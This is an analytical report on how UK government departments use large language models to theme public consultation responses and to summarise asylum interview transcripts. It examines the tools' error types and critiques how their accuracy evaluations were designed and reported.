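# AI summaries of public consultation responses and asylum interviews in UK government

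## How consultations and asylum claims are handled, and where AI summaries enter

UK government departments use large language models (LLMs) to condense what people tell them. LLMs are computer systems trained on large amounts of text that write new text in reply to instructions. Departments that run public consultations use them to sort thousands of written responses into themes. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses one to summarise asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. Officials and contractors had long condensed this material by hand, and LLMs take over particular steps in those older procedures. The consequences of an error depend a good deal on the step in which it occurs.

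### Public consultations

A public consultation invites anyone with an interest in a proposal to comment on it before the government decides. The Scottish Government publishes about 100 a year, and the Department for Transport runs about 55. According to the Scottish Government's public guidance, a consultation paper usually sets out the issue and asks questions, people answer online, by email or by letter, and officials or a research contractor analyse the answers after the closing date. Because people choose whether to respond, the results can show the range of views and the reasons given for them, but not how much support a proposal has among the general public.

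Public authorities have no general duty to consult. *Policy Squared?* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) lists four situations in which a duty arises: a statute requires consultation, the authority has promised it, the authority has an established practice of consulting, or a failure to consult would be conspicuously unfair. Courts then apply the Gunning principles, which require the authority to consult while the proposal is still at a formative stage, allow enough time and information, and properly consider the responses (Mondaq, *Playing The Odds*).

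The number of consultations may fall. In September 2026 the First Secretary of State, the Chancellor and the Attorney General wrote to all ministers that departments should consult formally only where statute requires it, where not consulting would be conspicuously unfair, or where ministers see a good case for it (HM Treasury, *The Simplification and Agency of Government*, 2026). Statute still requires many consultations. Using its own AI tool, the Cabinet Office counted around 7,000 consultation duties in legislation (*‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*, 2026).

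Few of the people who act on a consultation read all of the responses. For *Better consultations, better evidence*, Colson and Geeson (2017) interviewed eleven civil servants and one contractor about how they handled responses. One or more members of the policy team read every response and logged it in a table with a summary of two or three lines. If there were too many responses for the team, a contractor sometimes did the logging. Most policy leads, the officials in charge of the proposal, then worked from the table and a summary document. The summary document also informed the advice to ministers and the government's published response. Ministers could therefore be relying on advice based on a summary of the responses well before any department used an LLM.

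Analysts code the responses to large consultations by matching each piece of free text to items on a list of themes. The Department for International Trade's *Consultation methodology* describes how the research company Ipsos MORI did this for four consultations on trade agreements in 2018. The coding team read the first 50 responses to each open question and drafted a list of codes, each standing for one distinct point. Coders then worked through the remaining responses, attaching as many codes as each one needed and proposing a new code when somebody raised a new point. The department received the updated list every week. Supervisors and executives checked at least 10% of the coded responses. At the analysis stage, the team grouped the detailed codes into fewer themes.

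Coding the responses produces a grid. In the template that accompanies NatureScot's *Methodology for analysing consultation responses* (2025), each row is a response, each column is a code, and the analyst enters a 1 where the code applies. Each column's total is the number of respondents who made that point, so the report to ministers can present the themes in order of frequency, with quotations. Some analysts still do all of this by hand. Researchers at the firm Alma Economics read in full every answer to the open questions in the Scottish Government consultation *Scotland's draft Climate Change Plan 2026-2040*, which closed in January 2026.

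Human coding also has weaknesses. An earlier Scottish Government analysis of responses on draft home education guidance acknowledged that the analyst's voice is present in the results alongside the respondent's. The Consultation Institute notes that people often say what would make a proposal acceptable to them, but these suggestions never reach the decision report if the list has no code for them. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. The civil servants whom Colson and Geeson interviewed cared more about evidence than headcounts, and one response with new evidence could count for more than a hundred unsupported objections.

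Responses sometimes change policy. The Scottish Government's *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* drew 2,207 responses, 132 of them from organisations. Ministers had proposed three groups of procedures with different rules on who could carry them out and where, and respondents disagreed about the middle group. The government later moved some procedures between groups.

Under the Cabinet Office's *Consultation Principles 2018*, departments should state how many responses they received, explain how these informed the policy, and normally publish their reply within 12 weeks. Colson and Geeson found that drafting and clearing the reply often left less time to think about what people had said. Consult, the UK government's tool for finding themes in responses and assigning each response to them, takes over much of the reading and coding that comes before drafting.

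### From asylum interview to decision

A person who claims asylum in the UK first has a short screening interview and then, in most cases, a longer substantive one, usually by video and with an interpreter if necessary. A Home Office caseworker, also called a decision-maker, asks the questions. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, counted 15 units that interview adult applicants and decide their initial claims. The Home Office's guidance for interviewers, *Asylum interviews* (2025), describes the interview as one of the main opportunities for applicants to give evidence of why they need protection, and for the caseworker to draw out and test that evidence.

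The Immigration Rules require a written report of every interview. According to *Claim asylum in the UK*, the government's page for applicants, the caseworker makes notes in an interview record, and the applicant gets a copy at the end and an audio recording later. Sources differ on how closely the record follows the spoken words. Baroness Williams of Trafford, then a Home Office minister, described it as a full verbatim transcript in a parliamentary answer of July 2020, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Refugees* (2020). *Asylum interviews in the UK*, a pilot study from the University of Birmingham, found that it is sometimes only in note form. Home Office guidance allows interviewers to read the record over with the applicant only in exceptional circumstances. It also mentions cases in which the interviewer has summarised a particularly lengthy answer, so an LLM summary of the record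 may condense answers that were already summarised.

The decision-maker then weighs the account against the screening interview, any documents or medical reports, and Country Policy and Information Notes (CPINs), which are Home Office papers on conditions in particular countries. They then issue a letter that grants protection or refuses it with reasons. A refused applicant normally has 14 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. Lenegan's *Regular procedure* explains that a judge there can look again at both facts and law and can take evidence that the Home Office never saw. A further appeal to the Upper Tribunal is possible only on a point of law. Judges allowed 39.5% of the 14,117 asylum appeals they decided in 2025. The government has since proposed replacing these judges with adjudicators who need no legal experience, and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, has warned that this could lower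 the quality of appeal decisions.

Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and somebody has to go through them again at the decision stage, partly because the deciding official did not always conduct the interview. Lenegan notes that casework specialisms make it increasingly likely that the interviewer and decision-maker work in different regions. Staff turnover probably also makes it more common for a different official to decide the claim. Tuckett reports that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the role. Even an official who did conduct the interview may have heard many other accounts since. Some files hold more than one transcript, because the Home Office arranges a supplementary interview when the first fell short of its standards and a continuation interview when time ran out.

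The Immigration Rules also require decision-makers to consider all the evidence, including the applicant's spoken evidence. Much of that evidence is in small details. To assess whether an account is credible, an official compares answers that may be thirty pages apart and checks them against what the applicant said at screening. Lenegan says that inconsistencies in these details are a common reason for refusal.

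Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), the Home Office's tool for summarising interview transcripts, is used at this point. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says the tool is meant to reduce the mental load on decision-makers and speed up "(re)familiarisation" with a case. The Home Office applies the principle of the "human in the loop", under which only a person can make the decision. The principle does not specify how much of the transcript that person reads before deciding. A reader short of time may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

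### How an LLM produces a summary

An LLM writes a summary piece by piece. The tool sends the model the document and a prompt, the written instruction for the task. Based on its training on a very large body of writing, the model calculates how likely each possible word, or part of a word, is to come next. It adds one of the likely candidates to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the summary is complete. Because the document is part of the input, the likeliest continuations usually agree with it, and most of what a good current model states in a summary is accurate. But this basic procedure doesn't compare finished sentences with the source, so developers who want that check have to build it separately.

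Summarising an interview is open-ended because the model has to select from one long file and put the selection into new words. Two experienced caseworkers would write different summaries of the same transcript, so an evaluator has no single correct text to mark against. Labelling is narrower because the model receives many short texts and a fixed list of themes, and returns the themes that fit each text. An analyst can compare the model's labels with a colleague's and count the matches. Finding the themes is closer to summarising, since the model has to write the list itself.

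### Fabrication, distortion, omission and mislabelling

Suppose a shopkeeper tells his interviewer that a militia demanded money from him in May and burned his shop in August. He fled to his uncle's house in another city. Three weeks later one of the militiamen came to that house and asked for him by name.

A summary might add that he reported the fire to the police, which he never said. This is a fabrication, a statement that the source does not support, often called a hallucination. Another might change the fire into a threat by the militia to burn the shop. This is a distortion, an altered account of something in the transcript. A third might give the demand, the fire and the flight correctly but leave out the visit to the uncle's house. An omission here means a fact in the source that matters to the decision but is missing from the summary. The visit matters because the Home Office can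 refuse a claim if the applicant could live safely in another part of their home country, and the visit is this applicant's best evidence that he could not.

Mislabelling is the equivalent error in a consultation. Suppose a department proposes lower speed limits on rural roads. One respondent writes that she would support them if the bus timetable stayed the same, because her father relies on the 8.15 to reach his dialysis appointments. The model labels her response only as "supports lower limits". The label is defensible, but it omits her condition, which is the part a policy team could use.

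A decision-maker who reads only the summary has some chance of catching the fabricated police report, because it may clash with another document in the file or simply look odd. Searching the transcript for the word "police" will then settle the matter in a minute. The missing visit is harder to catch because the reader has nothing to search for. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, and the account of a man who lost his shop and moved in with his uncle reads as complete. Finding the gap means reading the transcript, which is the work the summary was meant to reduce. The official who conducted the interview might remember the visit, but a different official may have taken over the file.

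An error also usually matters more in an asylum case than in a consultation. A mislabelled consultation response is normally one among thousands, and a few will hardly change the totals in a report to ministers. Such errors matter more if the response contained new evidence, or if the model misreads the same kind of response every time, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling out. An asylum summary concerns one person, and a missing fact can decide whether that person receives protection or is refused. An appeal can correct the mistake, but the applicant has 14 days to lodge it, and Lenegan reports that most applicants cannot find a legal aid lawyer to help.

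## The Consult tool and its first test in Scotland

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult without an outside supplier. It is part of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. The main argument for it was that it would save money. According to a May 2025 UK government press release, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, officials spend around 75,000 days a year analysing about 500 consultations, at a staffing cost of £20 million.

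Consult had its first live test on the Scottish Government's consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers and laser hair removal, which ran from 20 December 2024 to 14 February 2025. The accuracy figures come from the Incubator, which both built and evaluated the tool.

### From responses to a list of themes

Consult is a chain of prompts sent to a general-purpose LLM. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record of how the tool works, lists the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on Microsoft's cloud service. The Incubator did not train the model further. The Incubator's engineers had first tried BERTopic, an older kind of software that groups similar texts, but users found the topics hard to understand, could not easily supply their own list, and had difficulty assigning several topics to one response.

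One prompt adds background on the policy to the consultation question. Another classifies each answer as for or against the proposal. The model then reads the answers in batches sorted by that classification and lists the themes in each batch. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, DSIT's example themes include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Further prompts merge overlapping themes and reword the remaining ones so they no longer express agreement or disagreement.

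The Incubator has published the code for these steps as a free package called ThemeFinder. The Incubator for AI's technical documentation, *API reference*, covers a later version than the one the Scottish officials used, so the settings may have changed. By default, the model reads 50 answers at a time to find themes, then receives the themes in batches of 75 to merge. The code sets a target of 30 or fewer themes, although the developers write in their note on merging that there is no artificial target. It repeats the merge until it reaches that target, or until two passes in a row fail to shorten the list, and then merges once more.

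A point only one respondent makes therefore has to stay separate through several rounds of merging to appear on the list under its own name. An optional routine cuts the list further, to about ten themes, and by default discards any below a 10% threshold for significance. The Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder*, the package's download page, still advises against using the package for critical work.

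### How officials edit the list

Officials then revise the themes before the model assigns any of them to responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how four Scottish policy officials did this. For each question, an official read Consult's proposed list, a longer list from before the final merge, and sample responses for each theme. The group discussed which themes to merge, split, add or reword, and an engineer made the changes. The officials then reviewed the new list, repeating the process until everyone accepted it. They split one theme about all protected characteristics (the personal traits covered by equality law) into a separate theme for each.

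The officials called the first list a useful starting point but found the editing hard. They initially saw three sample responses per theme, which was too few to judge whether a theme was sound, and the Incubator raised the number to ten. The work took longer than they had expected and got no easier from one question to the next. They also worried about making mistakes, because nobody could change the list after signing it off. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process was not sustainable in this form for future consultations.

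### Assigning themes and checking them

In theme mapping, the model receives a batch of answers, 20 by default in the published code, together with the final list of themes. It returns none, one or several themes for each answer. The code checks that each result goes back to the right answer and sets aside any answers the model failed to process. In Scotland the model could also choose "Other", for a reason missing from the list, or "No Reason Given".

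Six Scottish officials divided the answers among themselves, with only one official checking each answer. Their screen showed the question and a single answer on the left and the list of themes on the right, with Consult's choices already ticked. The official changed any ticks that seemed wrong, saved the result and moved on to the next answer.

The last component is a dashboard that shows the policy team how often each theme occurs and which themes tend to occur together. The Incubator was still developing it during the Scottish test. The version used on a later consultation, described in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), also lets officials open the original responses included in a count.

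### Precision, recall and the F1 score

To measure accuracy, Makinson and colleagues treated the official's final choice of themes as correct and compared Consult's choice with it. Suppose Consult picks themes A, B and D for an answer, and the official settles on A, B and C. Consult has wrongly included D, a false positive, and missed C, a false negative.

Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the person also chose. Here it is 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the person's themes that the tool found, which is also 2 out of 3, or 0.67. The F1 score combines them:

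F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 = 2 × (0.67 × 0.67) ÷ (0.67 + 0.67) = 0.67

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a type of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool can't score well by ticking every theme. If the list had 16 themes and the official chose two, a tool that ticked all 16 would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.125, and its F1 score would be only 0.22.

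Makinson and colleagues calculated a score for each answer and averaged the scores, so a long answer with many themes counted no more than a short one. They left out answers with no themes, for which the score is undefined.

### Results of the Scottish test

Consult's average F1 score was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.77). Officials left its themes unchanged for 60% of answers, but their corrections to the rest were often substantial. Unchanged answers score 1, so the other 40% must have averaged only about 0.4. This estimate is rough because the average excludes answers with no themes. An answer would score 0.4 if, for example, Consult picked three themes, the official picked two, and they had one in common.

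There is no agreed threshold for a good F1 score. Makinson and colleagues cite explanatory web pages that put it at 0.7 or 0.8, and acknowledge that lower scores are acceptable in some contexts. These are general rules of thumb and don't show how accurate a summary of public opinion needs to be.

The evaluators plotted the F1 score for each question on a chart, but gave question-by-question numbers only for the theme rankings. They ranked the themes by how often Consult assigned them, ranked them again by how often they appeared after the officials' corrections, and counted how many places each theme moved.

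| Question | Largest move (places) | Average move (places) | Themes on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.88 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.25 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.17 | 12 |

Most themes moved one place or not at all, but in four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. No other theme moved more than two.

Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them. Officials added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times, and a few themes accounted for a large share of the changes. Consult also rarely labelled an answer as falling outside the list of themes. It used "Other" 47 times, while officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", meaning they had found a reason that Consult missed.

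Both the model and the officials contributed to this. Officials sometimes chose "Other" because they had overlooked a theme on the list or wanted somewhere to put negative comments. When they went back to these answers, they often found that Consult's original long list had covered the point, but either the final merge or their own editing had removed the theme. They concluded that they should have changed the list less.

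Officials took a median of 23 seconds to check an answer, and they checked 77% of answers in under a minute. Answers that took less than five seconds averaged 12 words, and those that took more than a minute averaged 138. Makinson and colleagues infer that officials gave complex answers the time they needed. That may be so, but the checks were still quick. Answers that took 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which most people can read in about 12 seconds. That left the official perhaps another 12 seconds to compare the answer with a list of 10 to 18 themes, which is probably enough time to notice a wrongly ticked theme but may not be enough to notice that one is missing.

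The claim that Consult saved time in Scotland is based on what officials said, including one who told the researchers it had saved "a heck of a lot of time". The evaluators did not time officials doing the same job without Consult.

### Were the results "nearly identical"?

The UK government said in the press release that Consult had provided "nearly identical results to officials". Makinson and colleagues had claimed only that the *rankings* of themes were near-identical. That description is fair for the rankings, apart from the few themes that moved a long way, but not for the labels on individual responses, since officials changed 40% of them.

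The officials saw Consult's ticks before making their own choices, and if they did nothing, Consult's choice became the official one and counted as agreement. The wording also wrongly suggests two separate analyses that came out almost the same. The BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* reported that evaluators had compared Consult's findings with those of human experts "working in parallel".

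This arrangement can inflate the score a great deal. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in a controlled experiment with 410 online workers, who assigned themes from a fixed list to excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions.

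One version of the experiment highlighted the suggestions in advance, much like Consult's ticked boxes. In that version, all five people accepted the same 38% of GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 8% when they had not seen them. The suggestions could also change which themes appeared common. People working unaided applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, while people who had seen GPT-4's labels applied it to 19. This moved the theme from last to joint second among the motivations for getting vaccinated. A comparison of rankings can therefore miss some of the tool's influence if the people producing the second ranking have seen the first.

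The size of the effect in Scotland is unknown. Schroeder and colleagues tested online workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and they note that experts might resist suggestions better. The Scottish officials knew the policy and made more than 2,400 changes, so they were not accepting everything. Still, the score of 0.76 measures how much they corrected after seeing Consult's answers. They would probably have agreed with Consult less if they had not seen its answers first.

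The Scottish test lacked a proper control, which would have been a sample of answers that officials labelled without seeing Consult's choices. Makinson and colleagues instead used an earlier, unpublished evaluation in which two people had reviewed the same responses. Those reviewers had an F1 score of 0.81 with each other and chose identical themes 62% of the time. The evaluators concluded that Consult differed from a reviewer about as much as one reviewer differs from another. But the earlier evaluation used different responses and different people from the Scottish test, and Consult's score of 0.76 was helped by officials seeing its choices already ticked. If the earlier pair worked from blank forms, the comparison favours Consult.

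DSIT describes an evaluation, completed in November 2024, in which two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions and a senior adviser supplied the correct answers. The two advisers agreed with each other on themes 62% of the time, the same figure as in the unpublished evaluation, so this is probably the same test. Each matched the senior adviser on 70–73% of themes, while Consult matched 62%. DSIT says that one adviser outperformed Consult and that Consult did comparably well to the other, though on these figures Consult scored lower than both.

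Consult did better on simpler tasks in that test. It matched the senior adviser about 95% of the time on whether a response answered the question, and about 85% of the time on whether the respondent supported the proposal. It also avoided clerical slips, whereas the advisers skipped responses, put labels in the wrong place or misapplied the method in 29 of 1,200 cases.

In later evaluations of Consult, two people reviewed some of the responses, which gives a better measure of how much people disagree, but those reviewers also saw Consult's labels first.

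### How rankings stay stable when labels are wrong

A ranking of themes depends only on the total for each theme. If Consult misses a theme in one response and wrongly assigns it to another, the total stays the same although both responses are labelled incorrectly. In principle, a tool could assign each theme to the right number of responses, choose those responses at random, and still produce a perfect ranking.

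Makinson and colleagues published detailed counts for Question 2, which they chose as an illustration because it had the fewest themes. These are the seven most common:

| Theme | Consult's count | Removed by officials | Added by officials | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 84 | 16 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 18 | 70 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 2 | 35 | 142 |
| D | 61 | 13 | 14 | 62 |
| E | 68 | 11 | 17 | 74 |
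| F | 53 | 11 | 29 | 71 |
| G | 41 | 5 | 21 | 57 |

Officials made 27 corrections to theme D, but these mostly cancelled out, and its total rose by one. The corrections to theme G did not cancel out, because Consult had missed 21 of the 57 answers that belonged there. G still ranked seventh, because the gaps between its total and those of the themes above and below it were too large for the corrections to change its position.

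Errors that all go in the same direction can change the order of themes. Consult ranked theme A first, but officials removed more than a quarter of its labels for that theme and added 70 for theme B, so the two swapped places and B became the most common. The evaluators say Consult performed particularly well on this question. They describe the top three as unchanged, which is true of the themes but not of their order. They published letters in place of the theme names, so nobody outside the project can tell which argument lost first place.

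Swapping the first- and second-ranked themes may make little difference to a minister who reads about both. The labels matter more when an official uses the dashboard to find the responses behind a theme. An official who opened theme F in Consult's uncorrected version would have seen 53 answers, 11 of them wrongly included, and missed 29 that belonged there.

### What theme counts lose

Even perfect labels would leave out much of what respondents wrote, partly because the themes are worded neutrally. The Scottish Government had proposed letting practitioners without healthcare qualifications carry out certain procedures under the supervision of a healthcare professional. Its account of the results, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2025), describes two opposite objections. Some respondents thought supervision was a needless burden that undervalued competent practitioners.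 Others thought it gave clients too little protection, especially if the supervisor was not in the building. A neutral theme called "supervision" would combine these two groups. Consult's separate classification of answers as for or against the proposal would not separate them, because both groups were against it.

Counts also give little weight to rare arguments. Some respondents pointed out that one consultation option was confusing. It said that a procedure should take place "in either a licensed premises or in a HIS regulated setting" (HIS is Healthcare Improvement Scotland, which regulates private clinics). They worried that officials might read a vote for this option as a lack of preference, or as support for restricting the procedure to clinics. This comment affects how to interpret more than 2,000 multiple-choice answers, however few people made it. In another case, practitioners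 argued that electrocautery, which treats the skin with an electrically heated instrument, closely resembles electrolysis, which is already available under licence. A count could include their request for a different category but would omit the comparison with existing law.

Detailed submissions from organisations have a similar problem, because each adds at most one to a theme's count, the same as a single sentence from an individual. Before sharing the responses, the Scottish Government removed names, business names and respondents' connections to the industry. This protected people's privacy, but it left Consult with little information about whether an answer came from a professional body or a member of the public, unless the text revealed it.

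Answers to this consultation differed a good deal between groups of respondents. On injectable treatments such as Botox, the Scottish Government found that 75% of respondents from regulated or medical settings wanted only healthcare professionals to give them, compared with 29% of those from unregulated settings. Officials got this breakdown from the multiple-choice answers, without using Consult.

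ThemeFinder now includes a step that could recover some of this material. It flags responses that contain specific examples, data or detailed reasoning, so that officials know which ones to read in full. But when DSIT used ThemeFinder on a call for evidence with 800 responses, its staff still had to read all of them to write the report, according to a summary in the Incubator for AI's *Insights*.

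### What the Scottish Government disclosed, and what followed

The Scottish Government explained its use of Consult in the published analysis of the consultation. It said that this pilot was the tool's first use on a live consultation, and that it wanted to save staff time and avoid paying a contractor. It described how Consult generated themes and assigned responses to them, and how officials edited the list of themes, sometimes keeping a less common one because it mattered to the policy. It said that a member of the team had read every response and corrected the labels where necessary.

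The Scottish Government said its officials removed personal details from the free-text responses before sharing them. The Incubator assured the officials that the responses would stay within Microsoft's secure cloud, that nobody would use them to train the model, and that it would delete its copy after six months.

The Scottish Government referred readers to the Incubator's evaluation for accuracy figures. In its own account of the method, it did not mention how many labels officials changed, or that they saw Consult's labels first. It described the free-text answers on how to group the procedures with phrases such as "the most mentioned themes" and "a significant minority" instead of numbers, and combined the answers with evidence from letters and meetings. Consult's mistakes probably had little effect on the published findings, because officials had corrected the labels and read the responses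 themselves.

That protection depends on officials checking each response. In the same press release, the UK government announced that departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without this full check. The Scottish officials had said they would like to check fewer responses but needed more confidence in the labels first.

By 2026 Consult had supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page for civil servants, still presents the Scottish figures, including the F1 score of 0.76, as its evidence. Departments that want the tool must join a waiting list, and the government plans to widen access in 2027.

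## Larger consultations: the Independent Water Commission and the Department for Transport

The Scottish officials could correct all of Consult's labels because they had only 2,207 responses. Teams with larger consultations checked a sample and accepted the rest unchecked. Evaluators mostly judged whether that was safe by testing whether the tool's labels matched people's labels as closely as people's labels matched each other.

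### The Independent Water Commission

The government set up the Independent Water Commission to review the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The commission's call for evidence had 73 questions and ran from 27 February to 23 April 2025. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses.

Consult sorted the responses into themes in about two hours at a cost of £240, according to the UK government's October 2025 press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so they can only have checked a sample.

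Two groups of experts took part in the evaluation. Consult agreed with at least one of them almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to find a match when each group had only one. A fairer measure is how often Consult matched a single group. If agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, the published percentages put that average between about 60% and 69%. The lower figure assumes that Consult matched one group on all of the 45% of responses where the groups differed, the most it could match there, and both groups on another 38% (38 + 45 ÷ 2). The higher figure assumes that it matched both groups on all of the 55% where they agreed, and one group on another 28% (55 + 28 ÷ 2). Consult's agreement with a single group was therefore between 5 and 14 points higher than the groups' agreement with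 each other, instead of 28. The F1 scores also show a modest gap, with 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and each group, and 0.74 between the groups.

In an interim summary in June 2025, the Independent Water Commission reported a "high level of alignment" between the tool and human reviewers, and promised more detailed analysis in its final report. The final summary of responses in July repeated the claim but gave no score. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test. When asked about publishing the submissions, the environment minister Emma Hardy (2025), in *Independent Water Commission*, said the decision was up to the commission.

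Water companies, regulators and charities sent long submissions that did not follow the questionnaire. The commission left these out of Consult's theme counts, and policy experts read them individually.

### How the Department for Transport's tool works

The Department for Transport built its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers four live consultation exercises with about 198,000 answers to 32 questions. Most of the answers came from a consultation on the rules for booking driving tests. According to Google, the CAT uses the company's Gemini models and runs on its Vertex AI platform.

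Like Consult, the CAT drafts a list of themes, which officials edit, and then assigns themes to each answer. But it repeats the first and last steps several times. To find themes, several LLM passes, which the department calls "analysts", each read all the answers in a different random order, because a model's attention to a passage can depend on its position. The CAT then merges their lists into one. To assign themes, several models label each answer, and the CAT keeps a theme only if most of them choose it.

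The CAT also lists "golden insights" separately. These are rare points that may matter to policy, and points like these are the most likely to disappear when Consult merges its themes. The final lists for the live exercises had 480 main themes and 749 golden insights.

The most useful difference between the CAT and Consult is the human check. Consult showed the Scottish officials sample responses for each theme it had found, which is a poor way to discover a theme it had missed. Officials using the CAT must read a random sample of all the answers and compare what they find with the tool's list of themes. They can then add, remove, merge or reword themes.

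A calculator suggests how many answers to read. In the department's example, a question has 5,000 answers and 15 themes, each present in at least 5% of answers, and the calculator recommends reading 120 to be about 95% confident of seeing every theme. That number depends heavily on the 5% assumption. The chance that the sample misses a theme is (1 − the theme's frequency)^120, which is about 0.2% for a theme in 5% of answers but about 30% for a theme in 1%. The sample is therefore a poor way to catch golden insights, which are rare by definition.

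The department made it optional for officials to check the labels on individual answers, because it thought their time was better spent on the list of themes and on reading responses for the final report. It drafted an algorithmic transparency record, the standard public description of a government AI tool, but does not appear to have published it.

### The CAT's accuracy

In the department's tests, researchers who had not seen the CAT's results found 165 themes in the answers to 11 questions. The CAT found 124 of these (75%), with a range of 57% to 85% for individual questions. Only half of the CAT's themes matched one of the researchers'. The others may have been real points that the researchers missed, points they thought too minor to list, or fabrications. The department did not distinguish between these possibilities because it had used another LLM to do the matching.

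The CAT then labelled about 9,100 answers using the human list of themes and had an F1 score of 0.75, ranging from 0.62 to 0.90 by question. In the live exercises, social researchers instead reviewed the CAT's labels on 720 answers and changed the ones they disagreed with, and its score was 0.93. Seeing the labels first probably explains a good part of the difference, given how much GPT-4's score rose in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. It may not explain all of it, because the live answers were different and the department had upgraded the models for some of them.

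In the blind test the CAT tended to add themes, whereas Consult had tended to miss them. The CAT's recall was 0.90 and its precision was 0.71. Dividing recall by precision suggests that it assigned roughly a quarter more themes than people did, but both figures are averages over answers, so the estimate is not exact. Reviewers of the live results also thought the CAT sometimes read "too much between the lines", and it occasionally got wrong whether a respondent was pleased or annoyed.

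Officials receive a 95% confidence interval with each theme's percentage, but the interval doesn't account for these mistakes. The CAT calculates it by repeatedly resampling the labelled answers, which shows how much the percentage might vary with a different set of respondents. For a theme assigned to 20% of 25,600 answers, the interval would run from about 19.5% to 20.5% even if a fifth of those labels were wrong. The developers had hoped to use the model's probabilities to identify doubtful labels, but it gave a probability close to 100% to every label they tested, including the ones people rejected.

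On the evidence so far, neither tool seems to do much worse for particular groups. Demographic characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the CAT's accuracy, but the test used online workers and included only 11 people aged 70 or over. Consult's scores on a consultation about disability benefits were nearly the same for disabled and non-disabled respondents.

### Agreement between human coders as a yardstick

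Experienced coders disagree about what a response means, so no tool can match all of them. If two competent people have an F1 score of 0.74 with each other, a tool that scores 0.74 with either of them may be doing the job about as well as a person, and a target of 0.95 would make no sense. Agreement between people is therefore the right standard, provided the people are suitable and work separately.

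The measure matters too. The CAT and human coders agreed on more than 92% of all labelling decisions, but most themes are absent from most answers, and two coders who leave a box empty have agreed. Suppose there are 15 themes and each coder ticks two. If they have no theme in common, they still agree on 11 of the 15 boxes, or 73%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

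If the coders have one theme in common, they agree on 13 boxes, or 87%. Chance agreement is about 77%, so kappa is (0.867 − 0.769) ÷ (1 − 0.769) = 0.42.

The department compared the CAT with human coders on ten questions:

| Questions | Human coders | Kappa between people | Kappa between CAT and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight test questions | Online workers | 0.34–0.54 | 0.37–0.56 |
| Survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine | Social researchers, who edited the CAT's labels | 0.75 | 0.92 |
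| One question on national transport strategy | Department researchers, who worked without the CAT | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The department concluded that the CAT generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. But on the eight test questions, the people were online workers, who did not agree with each other very much. The last row is the closest to ordinary consultation work, and there the two professional researchers agreed with each other considerably more than the CAT agreed with them. That row covers a single question, and its human figure comes from 50 answers. The researchers had also written the list of themes together, which would have helped them agree, but human coding teams normally do that.

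The same two researchers' results show why coders should work separately. They labelled answers to that question independently, and their kappa was 0.77. On two other questions, they saved time by having one researcher label the answers and the other review a tenth of them, and their agreement was 0.99.

Reviewers who evaluated Consult saw its labels first. In the largest evaluation, Makinson and colleagues had 125 people review answers to Pathways to Work, the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on disability benefits. The F1 score between Consult and a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The department used 0.710 as its pass mark, according to the *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation*.

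This design makes the mark easy to pass. Suppose two reviewers each change Consult's labels on 20 of 100 answers, with no overlap. Each agrees with Consult on 80, but they agree with each other on only 60. Consult is closer to the reviewers than they are to each other because both started from its labels. The result shows that reviewers often made different changes, but not whether they would have chosen Consult's themes on their own.

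The two scores also came from different answers, and policy experts had commented on the themes in between. A smaller test on responses from a campaign website shows how much this can matter. When two people reviewed the same answers, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 with them, and they scored 0.48 with each other. In a later round with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored 0.86. Makinson and colleagues took the two rounds as evidence that Consult matched people and might surpass them, but only the first round, where Consult scored slightly lower, compared them on the same answers.

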